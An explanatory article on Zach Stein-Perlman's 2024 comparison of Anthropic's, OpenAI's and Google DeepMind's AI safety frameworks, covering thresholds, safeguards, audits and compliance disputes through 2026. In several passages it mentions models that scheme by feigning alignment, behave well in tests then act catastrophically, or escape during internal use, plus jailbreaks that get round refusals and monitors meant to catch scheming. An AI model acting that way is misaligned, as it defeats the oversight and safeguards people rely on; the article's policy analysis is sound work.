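# Zach Stein-Perlman's "The current state of RSPs": an outside comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks

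## What did the post compare, and by what standard?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test those models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Many writers also call such a policy a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, though that is strictly the title of the one published in 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 4 November 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman's *The current state of RSPs* compared three frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. He wrote the post for the blog of AI Lab Watch, a website he ran alone, where he scored AI companies on safety. It also appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who work on AI risk.

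Stein-Perlman introduced the post as a reference post with "no novel facts and almost no novel analysis". It examines only three frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. For each, he describes the basic structure in a paragraph, quotes parts of the text and adds a few verdicts, most of them one line long. He does not score or rank them. From Anthropic he quotes two capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary) and the full list of criteria for those safeguards. From OpenAI he quotes only the thresholds for cyberattacks and the rules on security, release and further development, and from DeepMind a single threshold. Readers can therefore check his view of Anthropic against the post far better than his view of DeepMind. He notes that several more companies have promised to publish a framework by February 2025. He also discusses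 Microsoft, because OpenAI seems to have a legal duty to share its models with Microsoft, which OpenAI's framework does not bind.

The three documents also differed in age. Stein-Perlman had posted about each as it came out, Anthropic's in September 2023, OpenAI's in December 2023 and DeepMind's in May 2024. Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, so he was comparing a three-week-old text with one that OpenAI had not changed for almost eleven months.

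### How a safety framework works

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) comes from METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a document in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or building stronger ones until those measures improve.

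METR illustrates the mechanism with a model that could walk someone through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to be confident that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help from the model. It would also need security good enough that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without restrictions. Without that confidence, the developer would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. Without that security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough. A developer that met both requirements could carry on, which matters because the same biological skill is useful in medicine.

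Anthropic had published its policy a week before METR's page appeared. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Stein-Perlman likes the idea because it lets people agree who otherwise would not. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who expects them in thirty years, or never, can still agree now on what a company should do if a particular warning sign appears. METR made the same case in 2023 to both supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Holden Karnofsky also made it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which is on the post's reading list. The argument is good, but it depends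 on both parties recognising the warning sign when it comes. If the text leaves room to dispute whether the sign has appeared, their old disagreement returns just when the company needs to act.

In a footnote to the reading list, he explains that it has no strong criticism of the idea because he had never read any that he thought was great, and adds that he believes the existing frameworks are inadequate. The list does include a sceptical dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). But its complaint that Anthropic's policy has no real teeth is about one document, and the speaker who makes it grants that something like an RSP could be great. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* goes further. It proposes, among other things, renaming the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments", having each one admit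 that nobody can show it to be sufficient, and asking risk-management experts whether the existing ones keep risk to a reasonable level. METR had conceded part of this by late October 2023, when it edited its page to make clear that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. His footnote doesn't answer the rest of the objection, since a company can have thresholds and planned responses without having shown that the remaining risk is tolerable.

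### From three companies to sixteen

Governments had taken up the idea by the time of the post. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would identify the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how it would stay below that point. If no safeguard could keep the risks below that point, the company would not develop or release the model.

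Stein-Perlman's reaction that day, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), largely explains why he later wrote a reference post. Part of him thought this was the best commitment one could hope for, short of every company signing up to a specific framework. But he complained that hardly anyone paid attention to what the existing documents said or whether the companies were following them. People talked as if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and the others didn't, without going into more detail. A company could publish something basically meaningless and the public might not notice.

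By his count in February 2025, about half of the companies that had promised a framework met the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, when the number of signatories had grown to twenty. By then the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

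### Why the documents are vague

Stein-Perlman argues that even where people agree on which abilities are dangerous, it is hard to design good tests for them in advance. A virology exam is cheap to run, but a model can know the answers without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work, and a trial with real novices is slow and expensive. Safeguards are also hard to specify in advance, because nobody knows which ones are necessary and sufficient to avert the harm. So companies write thresholds in general terms, such as "significantly assist", and do not turn them into tests with pass marks. METR warned in 2023 that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that there was no assurance of finding measures that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

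This charitable explanation is probably correct for the thresholds, but it doesn't excuse vagueness about who will run the tests, how often, when the company will publish the results and who outside the company may check them. A company that leaves those details vague is choosing to, since specifying them requires no scientific breakthrough.

### The LeCun test

The standard Stein-Perlman names in the post is the LeCun test. It considers a hypothetical case in which another AI developer adopts a copy of the framework as binding policy and puts someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly "bullshit". A good framework would keep that developer's conduct safe even so, or would at least make sure that any failure happened "in a very visible and accountable way".

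The test comes from *The Checklist* (2024), an essay Sam Bowman had published two months earlier on what a company like Anthropic would have to get right. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he wrote in his own name and warned that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment by the company. The test's name presumably refers to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed such worries. Bowman compares the test to cybersecurity standards. A firm that follows a common standard such as SOC 2 probably gets some real protection, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it.

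Suppose a framework has this clause: "If a model shows significant ability to help with biological weapons, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release." The sceptic in charge could look at the test results and decide that the ability isn't significant. Or he could have the model trained to refuse the most obvious requests and decide that this safeguard is appropriate. Either way, he has broken no rule, and nobody outside the company learns that he had a decision to make.

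Now suppose the clause reads: "Before each release, an outside laboratory will ask forty volunteers without specialist training to attempt a harmless stand-in for the work, half using the model and half using a search engine. If the group with the model completes 20 per cent more of the steps, we will not release the model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed. We will publish both results within thirty days." This clause leaves the sceptic much less to decide, and if he skips the trial, outsiders will be able to tell because the report will be missing.

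The second clause comes closer but might still fail, because 20 per cent could be too high. If the real danger starts at 10 per cent, the company can follow its rule exactly and still release a dangerous model. If it sets the figure at 1 per cent to be safe, chance differences between two groups of twenty people will repeatedly hold up harmless models. Stein-Perlman seems to have this problem in mind when he writes that nobody knows how to write a framework that passes the test without being "extremely conservative". Any company could pass by promising to stop at the first hint of trouble, but few would make that promise or keep it.

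Bowman acknowledges the same tension in *The Checklist*. He warns that overly strict commitments could force Anthropic into a clearly unwarranted pause and damage its credibility, while commitments that are too detailed too early could tie it to "needless costly busywork". For models at ASL-4, the level in Anthropic's scheme that roughly covers near-human autonomy, he does not expect the company to be able to set detailed criteria in advance. It would instead commit to making a safety case, a report giving evidence that a system is safe under certain circumstances, and would set only high-level criteria for approving one. A sceptic who both wrote and approved that report would have a lot of discretion. The test is therefore an aspiration that Bowman, who invented it, expects to be hard to meet, and falling short of it is weak evidence of how one company compares with another.

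The LeCun test is also limited because it assumes the company will follow its policy. The imagined sceptic reads the policy as loosely as the words allow, but he doesn't ignore it or rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, as a real company might. In his comments on the Seoul commitments, Stein-Perlman had observed that good frameworks "probably require the right spirit to be implemented well". The test is a way to judge how much of the protection would remain without that spirit.

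### The fuller standard of February 2025

The November post has no list of criteria beyond this. Stein-Perlman published one three months later, in a short follow-up on the frameworks that other companies had released for the Paris summit. He divides a framework into four components and describes a "maximally lazy" version, which looks like a safety framework but does not change what the company does, and then a strong one.

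| Component | Maximally lazy version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Vague, or extremely high | Low enough that the response starts before a model could enable a catastrophe; ideally stated as test results, which he admits is hard |
| Evaluation | Unspecified or poor | Difficult tests of the relevant abilities, by people who know how to draw out everything a model can do |
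| Response | "We will make it safe" | Particular safeguards, with a stated way of telling whether they are good enough |
| Accountability | None | Published detail on the tests, and an outside auditor who comments publicly on the tests and the framework |

A company with the lazy version, he thought, had done little more than promise to deploy its AI safely.

He says the most about the response. Against misuse, he wants a skilled team to attack the finished safeguards and either get no real help from the model or need so much effort that doing harm is no easier than it would be without AI. Against scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while working against its developers' safety measures, he wants a monitoring system that can replace suspicious actions and pass the worst of them to human auditors. He thought every company was very far from being able to protect its weights against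 determined, sophisticated attackers, so he wants each company to admit this, call the risk unacceptable, and commit to much stronger security if all its competitors would do the same. His list does not include pausing development, which METR had made part of a good response in 2023.

Applying these criteria to the November verdicts involves some reconstruction, because Stein-Perlman wrote the criteria down later, with other companies in mind. But he evidently saw the two posts as consistent, since he referred readers of the follow-up to the November post for the older frameworks.

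Both versions of the standard combine questions that have different answers. One is how strong a framework is, meaning whether the company would be safe enough if it did everything in the text. Another is how specific it is, meaning whether an outsider could tell what the text requires. A rule that the chief executive must sign a form before every release is perfectly specific but protects nobody. "We will never release a dangerous model" would be about as strong as a commitment can get if it had any definite content. Neither strength nor specificity shows whether the company follows its framework, which has to be judged from evidence outside the document.

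The last question depends on the second, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise that has no clear meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them. It also found that a company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. For many of the gaps, some competitor had already written something better, so much of the weakness in these documents is not due to missing science.

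## How strong and specific did it find each company's framework?

### Anthropic

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more capable. In November 2024 the company held all its models to ASL-2, so the policy was mainly about when to move up to ASL-3. As Stein-Perlman summarises it, Anthropic would test its models at least every six months for three abilities: helping people acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, doing AI research, and hacking. If a model might have passed the CBRN threshold, Anthropic would apply the ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse and theft, and would restrict the model's release or pause training until those safeguards were in place. The AI research threshold would trigger only the safeguards against theft, and hacking had no threshold yet.

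Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model passes the CBRN threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare this with what the same people could do in up to a year with funding and the internet as it was in 2023.

Stein-Perlman concludes that "the thresholds are imprecise and the standards are abstract". Both complaints are easy to confirm in Anthropic's framework. The thresholds use the word "significantly" without giving a figure for it. To meet the ASL-3 standard against misuse, Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. But Anthropic says in a footnote, which the post leaves out, that it has not tried to set the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or the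 pass mark.

Even the six months is less firm than the summary suggests. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full round of tests. Stein-Perlman had complained about that word in October, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). When an Anthropic employee found the complaint contradictory, Stein-Perlman gave the example of a company that checks every two months. It could check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. He didn't expect Anthropic to test too rarely, but he was annoyed that such wording made it harder to write that Anthropic had clearly committed to something. His November post still more or less describes the six months as a clear commitment.

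The AI research threshold looks much more exact. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic measures that progress in effective compute. Effective compute grows tenfold when a model improves as much as it would have from ten times the computing power in training, whether the improvement came from more chips or better methods.

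Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. That figure is the product of three yearly gains: 4.2-fold from more computing power for training, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and 3-fold from improvements after the main training run. A model passes the threshold if two years of such progress happen, or seem likely to happen, in one. Two years of growth is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000-fold.

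Stein-Perlman had several doubts about this threshold. A company can't observe effective compute directly and has to infer it from noisy benchmark scores. By the time it had seen a 1,000-fold rise over the past year, progress would be even faster. He also suspected that the 3-fold figure, an informal estimate, was too high. Changing that one estimate to 2-fold gives yearly growth of about 24-fold and lowers the threshold from 1,000-fold to about 550-fold.

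He also calculated that doubling the overall rate of progress would require research to more than double its pace. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, all the acceleration has to come from the other two factors, which normally give 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold a year. They would have to give about 300-fold, which is 2.7 years of their normal progress in one year.

His more serious complaint is that ASL-4 will matter much more than ASL-3, but Anthropic had defined neither its thresholds nor its safeguards. Anthropic promised to test any model that needed ASL-3 against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, so it would have to write those thresholds by then, but it could set them as high as it liked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later post, similarly argues that without more of a plan, a promise that ASL-4 security will stop theft by state-level attackers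 is no better than "trust us".

### OpenAI

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to rate each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical risk in four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate each model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if that rating was High or lower. It would also tighten security by the time any rating without safeguards reached High.

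OpenAI rates a model High risk for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find valuable ways into well-defended systems and show that they work. OpenAI's example is an attack on an iPhone that needs no click from the owner. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

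Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds "very high". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high.

Stein-Perlman is harsher about OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI lists possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests, removing material from the training data or limiting access to trusted users. But it doesn't say how well the refusals must hold up or how it would test them. Without those details, he writes, the rule is barely more specific than "we will only deploy if it's safe".

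OpenAI's second rating doesn't supply that answer, though it should have. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why. A model with safeguards will refuse most test questions and so get a low rating, but a user who knows how to jailbreak it (get around the safeguards, for example by rewording a request) can still get the dangerous help. OpenAI did say it would try to test the "worst known case" with safeguards in place, which could include jailbreaks, but it set no standard for how hard the testers should try.

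OpenAI's rule on further development puzzled Stein-Perlman most. Refusals and user checks do little about a model still in training on the company's own servers, so it is unclear how OpenAI would bring a Critical model down to High. He says he may have misunderstood. He also found nothing directly about internal deployment. OpenAI could have used an unreleased High-risk model to write the company's own code, with tighter security as the only extra requirement.

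Stein-Perlman was much more hopeful about OpenAI's framework at first. On the day OpenAI published it, he wrote in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023) that he expected to be happy with the finished version. By May 2024, in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), he was calling OpenAI's framework "unpromising", though its text had not changed. His reasons by then included OpenAI's release of a new model without the risk scorecard he expected.

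### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) lists seven Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reaches the autonomy level if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind aims to test its models each time their effective compute grows sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a level, and DeepMind would write a response plan after a warning.

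DeepMind also describes five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but Stein-Perlman notes that it had not yet connected them to the capability levels. The numbering is unrelated, so a level 1 capability doesn't necessarily call for level 1 safeguards. If a model learned to copy itself onto rented servers, nobody could tell from the document whether DeepMind would keep the weights from its own researchers or continue with ordinary corporate security. He concludes that the document contains no plan for responding to dangerous capabilities and hardly any other commitments. In May he had noticed that DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never used "commit".

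Stein-Perlman does not discuss one sentence in DeepMind's framework that looks like a commitment. If a model triggers a warning before suitable safeguards are ready, DeepMind says it would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". One such protocol is a more precise warning test, so DeepMind could respond to a warning by writing another test. DeepMind also had not said which safeguards were suitable, so nobody outside could tell whether they were ready. The sentence therefore seems unlikely to justify a more favorable verdict than his.

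DeepMind staff answered Stein-Perlman's May criticisms in the comments. They said they preferred to try the framework and fix its problems first because the science was young, and that they were already testing models without formal commitments. They confirmed that "deployment" meant external deployment unless stated otherwise, and that the three-month interval also covered released models. He had complained that the security levels were mostly about who could access the weights, and they replied that Google already took many of the other measures, such as a programme against insider threats.

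Stein-Perlman welcomed the clarifications and admitted that he was "pretty ignorant" on the security points. He still worried mainly that a model might scheme and escape while DeepMind used it internally to develop AI. A DeepMind employee agreed that the safeguards targeted only misuse, because the company expected misuse risks to appear first.

### Was he too kind to Anthropic?

Two commenters, one in May and one in November, thought Stein-Perlman had been harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic for no good reason. This claim is easiest to check against the thresholds for AI research, because all three companies had one.

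| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work, or double the pace of AI progress | Apply ASL-3 security at least; specify further requirements later |
| OpenAI, High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Tighten security; hold back release until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium |
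| OpenAI, Critical | Do AI research fully autonomously, or survive and copy itself in the wild | Halt further development until safeguards bring the rating down to High; obtain evidence of alignment |
| DeepMind, level 1 | Speed up research significantly at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Write a response plan |
| DeepMind, level 2 | Fully automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | Write a response plan |

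Stein-Perlman calculates that the acceleration in Anthropic's threshold amounts to research going about 2.7 times as fast, which is close to DeepMind's level 1. OpenAI's High threshold is the lowest in the table.

Ben Smith made this point under the November post, arguing that a model would practically have to set off a runaway acceleration in AI before it met Anthropic's threshold, whereas OpenAI would respond to a significant step in that direction. He thought Anthropic's threshold was closer to OpenAI's Critical level. Stein-Perlman narrowed his claim in reply, saying that by "very high" he meant the Critical thresholds for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and persuasion, and the High threshold for cyberattacks. He agreed that the Critical threshold for autonomy did not feel so high. He said he had not intended a comparison with Anthropic, where most of what mattered would happen at ASL-4 and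 above. Those thresholds didn't exist, so he said one could think of them as infinitely high.

Smith was right about the text, and the post's unqualified "very high" is misleading. Anthropic had an earlier checkpoint, set at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and aimed to have ASL-3 security or be close to it by then. That narrows the gap somewhat, though it was only an aim.

The commenter in May objected to the words "promising" for Anthropic's policy and "unpromising" for OpenAI's. The commenter thought Stein-Perlman was rewarding Anthropic for not engaging with the hardest part of the problem, because OpenAI had at least given its best guess about how to handle very dangerous models, while Anthropic had left that part blank.

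Stein-Perlman disagreed. He found ASL-3 reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments unreasonable, and he thought it very important that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment. If Anthropic later set the ASL-4 threshold too high, or attached poor commitments to it, he would consider its policy at least as bad as OpenAI's. But Anthropic knew about this gap in its policy and said so, though he conceded that this was better evidence of what the company would do next than of its current commitments.

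Stein-Perlman was partly judging the company. As a judgment of the two documents, the commenter's view is stronger, because readers can criticise OpenAI's answer, even though it is a bad one, while Anthropic had yet to give one. Stein-Perlman also qualified his point about internal deployment in November, adding in a footnote that Anthropic's standard covered misuse by its own staff but not scheming by the model. The November post does not use the words "promising" or "unpromising".

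### Should a framework name its safeguards in advance?

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite made its policy less specific. The 2023 version had tied ASL-3 for autonomy to 50 per cent success on a set of tasks, and the new one had no such figure. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, complained that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions and was in effect asking for trust. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology matured. A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* wrote that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model.

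Stein-Perlman agreed with SaferAI in part. He thought Anthropic's AI research threshold was much higher than before, its standard against misuse was a bit weaker, and the policy as a whole was vaguer, but he did not think the security standard was weaker. He also pointed out that the old policy had been less precise than SaferAI suggested, because Anthropic had implied elsewhere in it that the tasks were only illustrative.

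At first he disliked the new security standard too. Anthropic had dropped specific measures, and the rest seemed to him more like a list of security themes than a specific commitment. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed. In the old text, Anthropic had promised protection against "non-state attackers". The new text lists which attackers are covered, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and the company's own employees, and which are not, such as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It is also clearer about how Anthropic should check its defences. Greenblatt thought these changes made the standard less vague where it mattered most, though he agreed that it would fail the LeCun test because the guidance on auditing was too imprecise.

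Stein-Perlman changed his mind about what companies should commit to. He wished that promising specific safeguards were best, but nobody yet knew which ones would be worth having, and a company that committed to the wrong ones would waste resources. He thought it was better to commit to a goal and a procedure for showing that the company had met it. He said strong versions of this approach require external auditing.

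Greenblatt and SaferAI can both be right, because he was talking about security and SaferAI mostly about thresholds. But the case for flexible safeguards depends on someone independent judging the result, and under Anthropic's procedure the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could yet audit this. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic could be trying much harder, for instance by giving METR better access before release and letting it publish what it found.

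### What the 2025 rewrites repaired

In February 2025, DeepMind partly fixed the main fault in its framework by recommending a security level for some of the capability levels. Stein-Perlman thought the recommended levels were low. He liked that DeepMind now discussed deceptive alignment (much the same thing as scheming) and monitoring as a safeguard against it. But he still found the framework "not very commitment-y", because DeepMind wrote that it might adjust the recommendations and that it "intends" to test its models regularly. DeepMind has since revised the framework again, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones.

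OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Stein-Perlman called the new one "clearly better" but "totally inadequate". The new framework covers the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company, and OpenAI no longer treats a low test score after safeguards are applied as proof that the safeguards work. He also thought the High threshold for AI self-improvement was low enough. A model meets it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

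Much of the vagueness remained. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase he thought was almost meaningless. Only cyberattack abilities clearly trigger the safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI seems willing to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is aligned. But a scheming model could behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic on a rare occasion after deployment. OpenAI also put off specifying its response to Critical capabilities, leaving the kind of gap that the commenter in May had criticised in Anthropic's framework.

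Anthropic has also rewritten its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The November verdicts are therefore about three documents that the companies have since replaced.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

In his February 2025 follow-up, Stein-Perlman judged these four companies' new frameworks to be vague and weak, and basically the "maximally lazy" kind. Microsoft promised "robust evaluation" without naming the tests, and its response to a dangerous result was further review and safeguards. He did think Microsoft took security seriously. Amazon set high, vague thresholds and promised measures to stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities, without saying how. He appreciated its list of current security practices. Meta's thresholds were also high and vague, but it suggested for the first time that it would not release the weights of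 a model with dangerous capabilities. None of these three frameworks covered alignment or internal deployment.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft, for future models that it was not yet developing. Stein-Perlman first put it in with the rest. A commenter objected that xAI had named its benchmarks and set concrete thresholds that were not extremely high. He looked again, agreed that this was mostly right and apologised for his "sloppiness". For misuse, the thresholds even seemed reasonably low.

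But he noticed that xAI, unlike the other companies, used them as scores that a model should stay below once its safeguards were in place. This has the same problem as OpenAI's second rating. A company could run the benchmark on a model trained to refuse, see it refuse almost everything, and call that a success. Here too, he wanted a skilled team to attack the safeguards.

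## Have the companies kept to their frameworks, and can outsiders check?

Stein-Perlman says little about this question. He writes that OpenAI had struggled to implement its framework and had reportedly rushed its evaluations, but seemed "mostly on track now". He doesn't say whether Anthropic or DeepMind had kept to theirs. DeepMind had committed to so little that it would have been hard to catch it breaking a commitment.

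OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without the scorecard of risk ratings that its framework describes, and did not publish the ratings until August. In between, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Anthropic's known lapses were smaller, and it disclosed the main ones itself. When it rewrote its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic said it had probably not underestimated its models by much, but Stein-Perlman did not believe this. An Anthropic employee then clarified that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the thresholds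 that better tests would probably not have changed the result. Stein-Perlman agreed with that part.

The three-day delay was a clear breach but almost certainly harmless. The weak tests were more worrying, because a company won't respond to a dangerous ability that its tests miss, but it is much harder to say whether they were a breach. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND, an American research institute, published a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, but by October Anthropic had still not published the list.

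### The "yellow line" dispute

In October 2024, Stein-Perlman also accused Anthropic of misreporting one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy at 50 per cent success on "the tasks" listed in an appendix. Anthropic treated that score as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. But in its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, it called 50 per cent on a set of five tasks a "yellow line", its internal term for a score above which it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, which it called the "red line".

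Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had turned a threshold into a mere warning. He wrote that he would have called this a lie, but the Anthropic staff he had explained it to seemed genuinely not to understand the problem. He thought their confusion was also pretty bad. He added that the underlying issue was not huge because the model had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had described the old wording as ambiguous. An employee who had worked on the policy replied that the disagreement was only about terminology, because a company should set its test score lower than the level at which the danger is definitely present. Stein-Perlman wasn't persuaded, because he found nothing in the 2023 policy that let Anthropic use its judgement once a model had scored 50 per cent.

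Another commenter went back to the appendix, where Anthropic had described a general kind of task, a simpler step towards surviving in the real world that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic had listed five tasks as examples and placeholders, and had warned that they would almost certainly change. The commenter took the threshold to be 50 per cent on tasks of that kind, and the five in the report to be only an early check. The commenter thought Anthropic was basically right but found the language confusing, and suspected that the company had either picked a poor early check or decided that the five tasks were unusually easy without saying so. Stein-Perlman apologised, and later said he thought he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it in public.

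This threshold had a pass mark and a stated level of difficulty, which is more than most thresholds in these documents have. Yet a person who spent much of his time reading safety frameworks misread it, and it took an insider and another careful reader to clear up the mistake. If Claude 3 Opus had scored 60 per cent on the five tasks, Anthropic could have said the tasks were only placeholders, and critics would have struggled to prove a breach.

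OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model rated High on cyberattacks. OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

### Could anyone audit a framework?

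An outside auditor could settle some of these disputes. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI promised in December 2023 to have qualified third parties audit its risk ratings, but that this seemed not to have happened. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. The companies sometimes let outsiders test models before release, but these evaluators mostly had neither deep enough access to test well nor advance permission to publish the results, and sometimes they ran out of time.

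Even a thorough audit of OpenAI would have missed Microsoft, which could apparently demand a dangerous model that OpenAI had withheld from the public.

An Anthropic employee told Stein-Perlman that no third party could yet do such an audit and called the idea "a fabricated option". He pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators. He also cited a post in which METR denied having an oversight role. Stein-Perlman answered that METR had complained in the same post about confidentiality agreements and poor access, and that Anthropic could fix both.

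A METR employee then accepted part of Anthropic's point, since METR had limited staff and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But the employee said the bigger obstacle was the companies' limited willingness to share access and information, especially for work that needed little of METR's time. For example, METR could comment on a planned evaluation, go through a checklist of good practice or place an observer inside a company. If METR ever had to skip an agreed test for lack of staff, it would expect to say so publicly, so that nobody blamed the company.

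The METR employee's argument was stronger. A shortage of auditors explains why a company can't get a full audit, but not why existing auditors aren't allowed to publish their findings.

### What outside reviewers can see now

Access has improved a lot since then. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material. METR thought this was much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that the process would not work if a developer tried to game it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

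METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

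What outside reviewers can check depends heavily on the terms of the review, and those terms differed between sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for the section on automated research, with a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

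Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of 2, roughly the threshold in its policy. In the private version, it wrote that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

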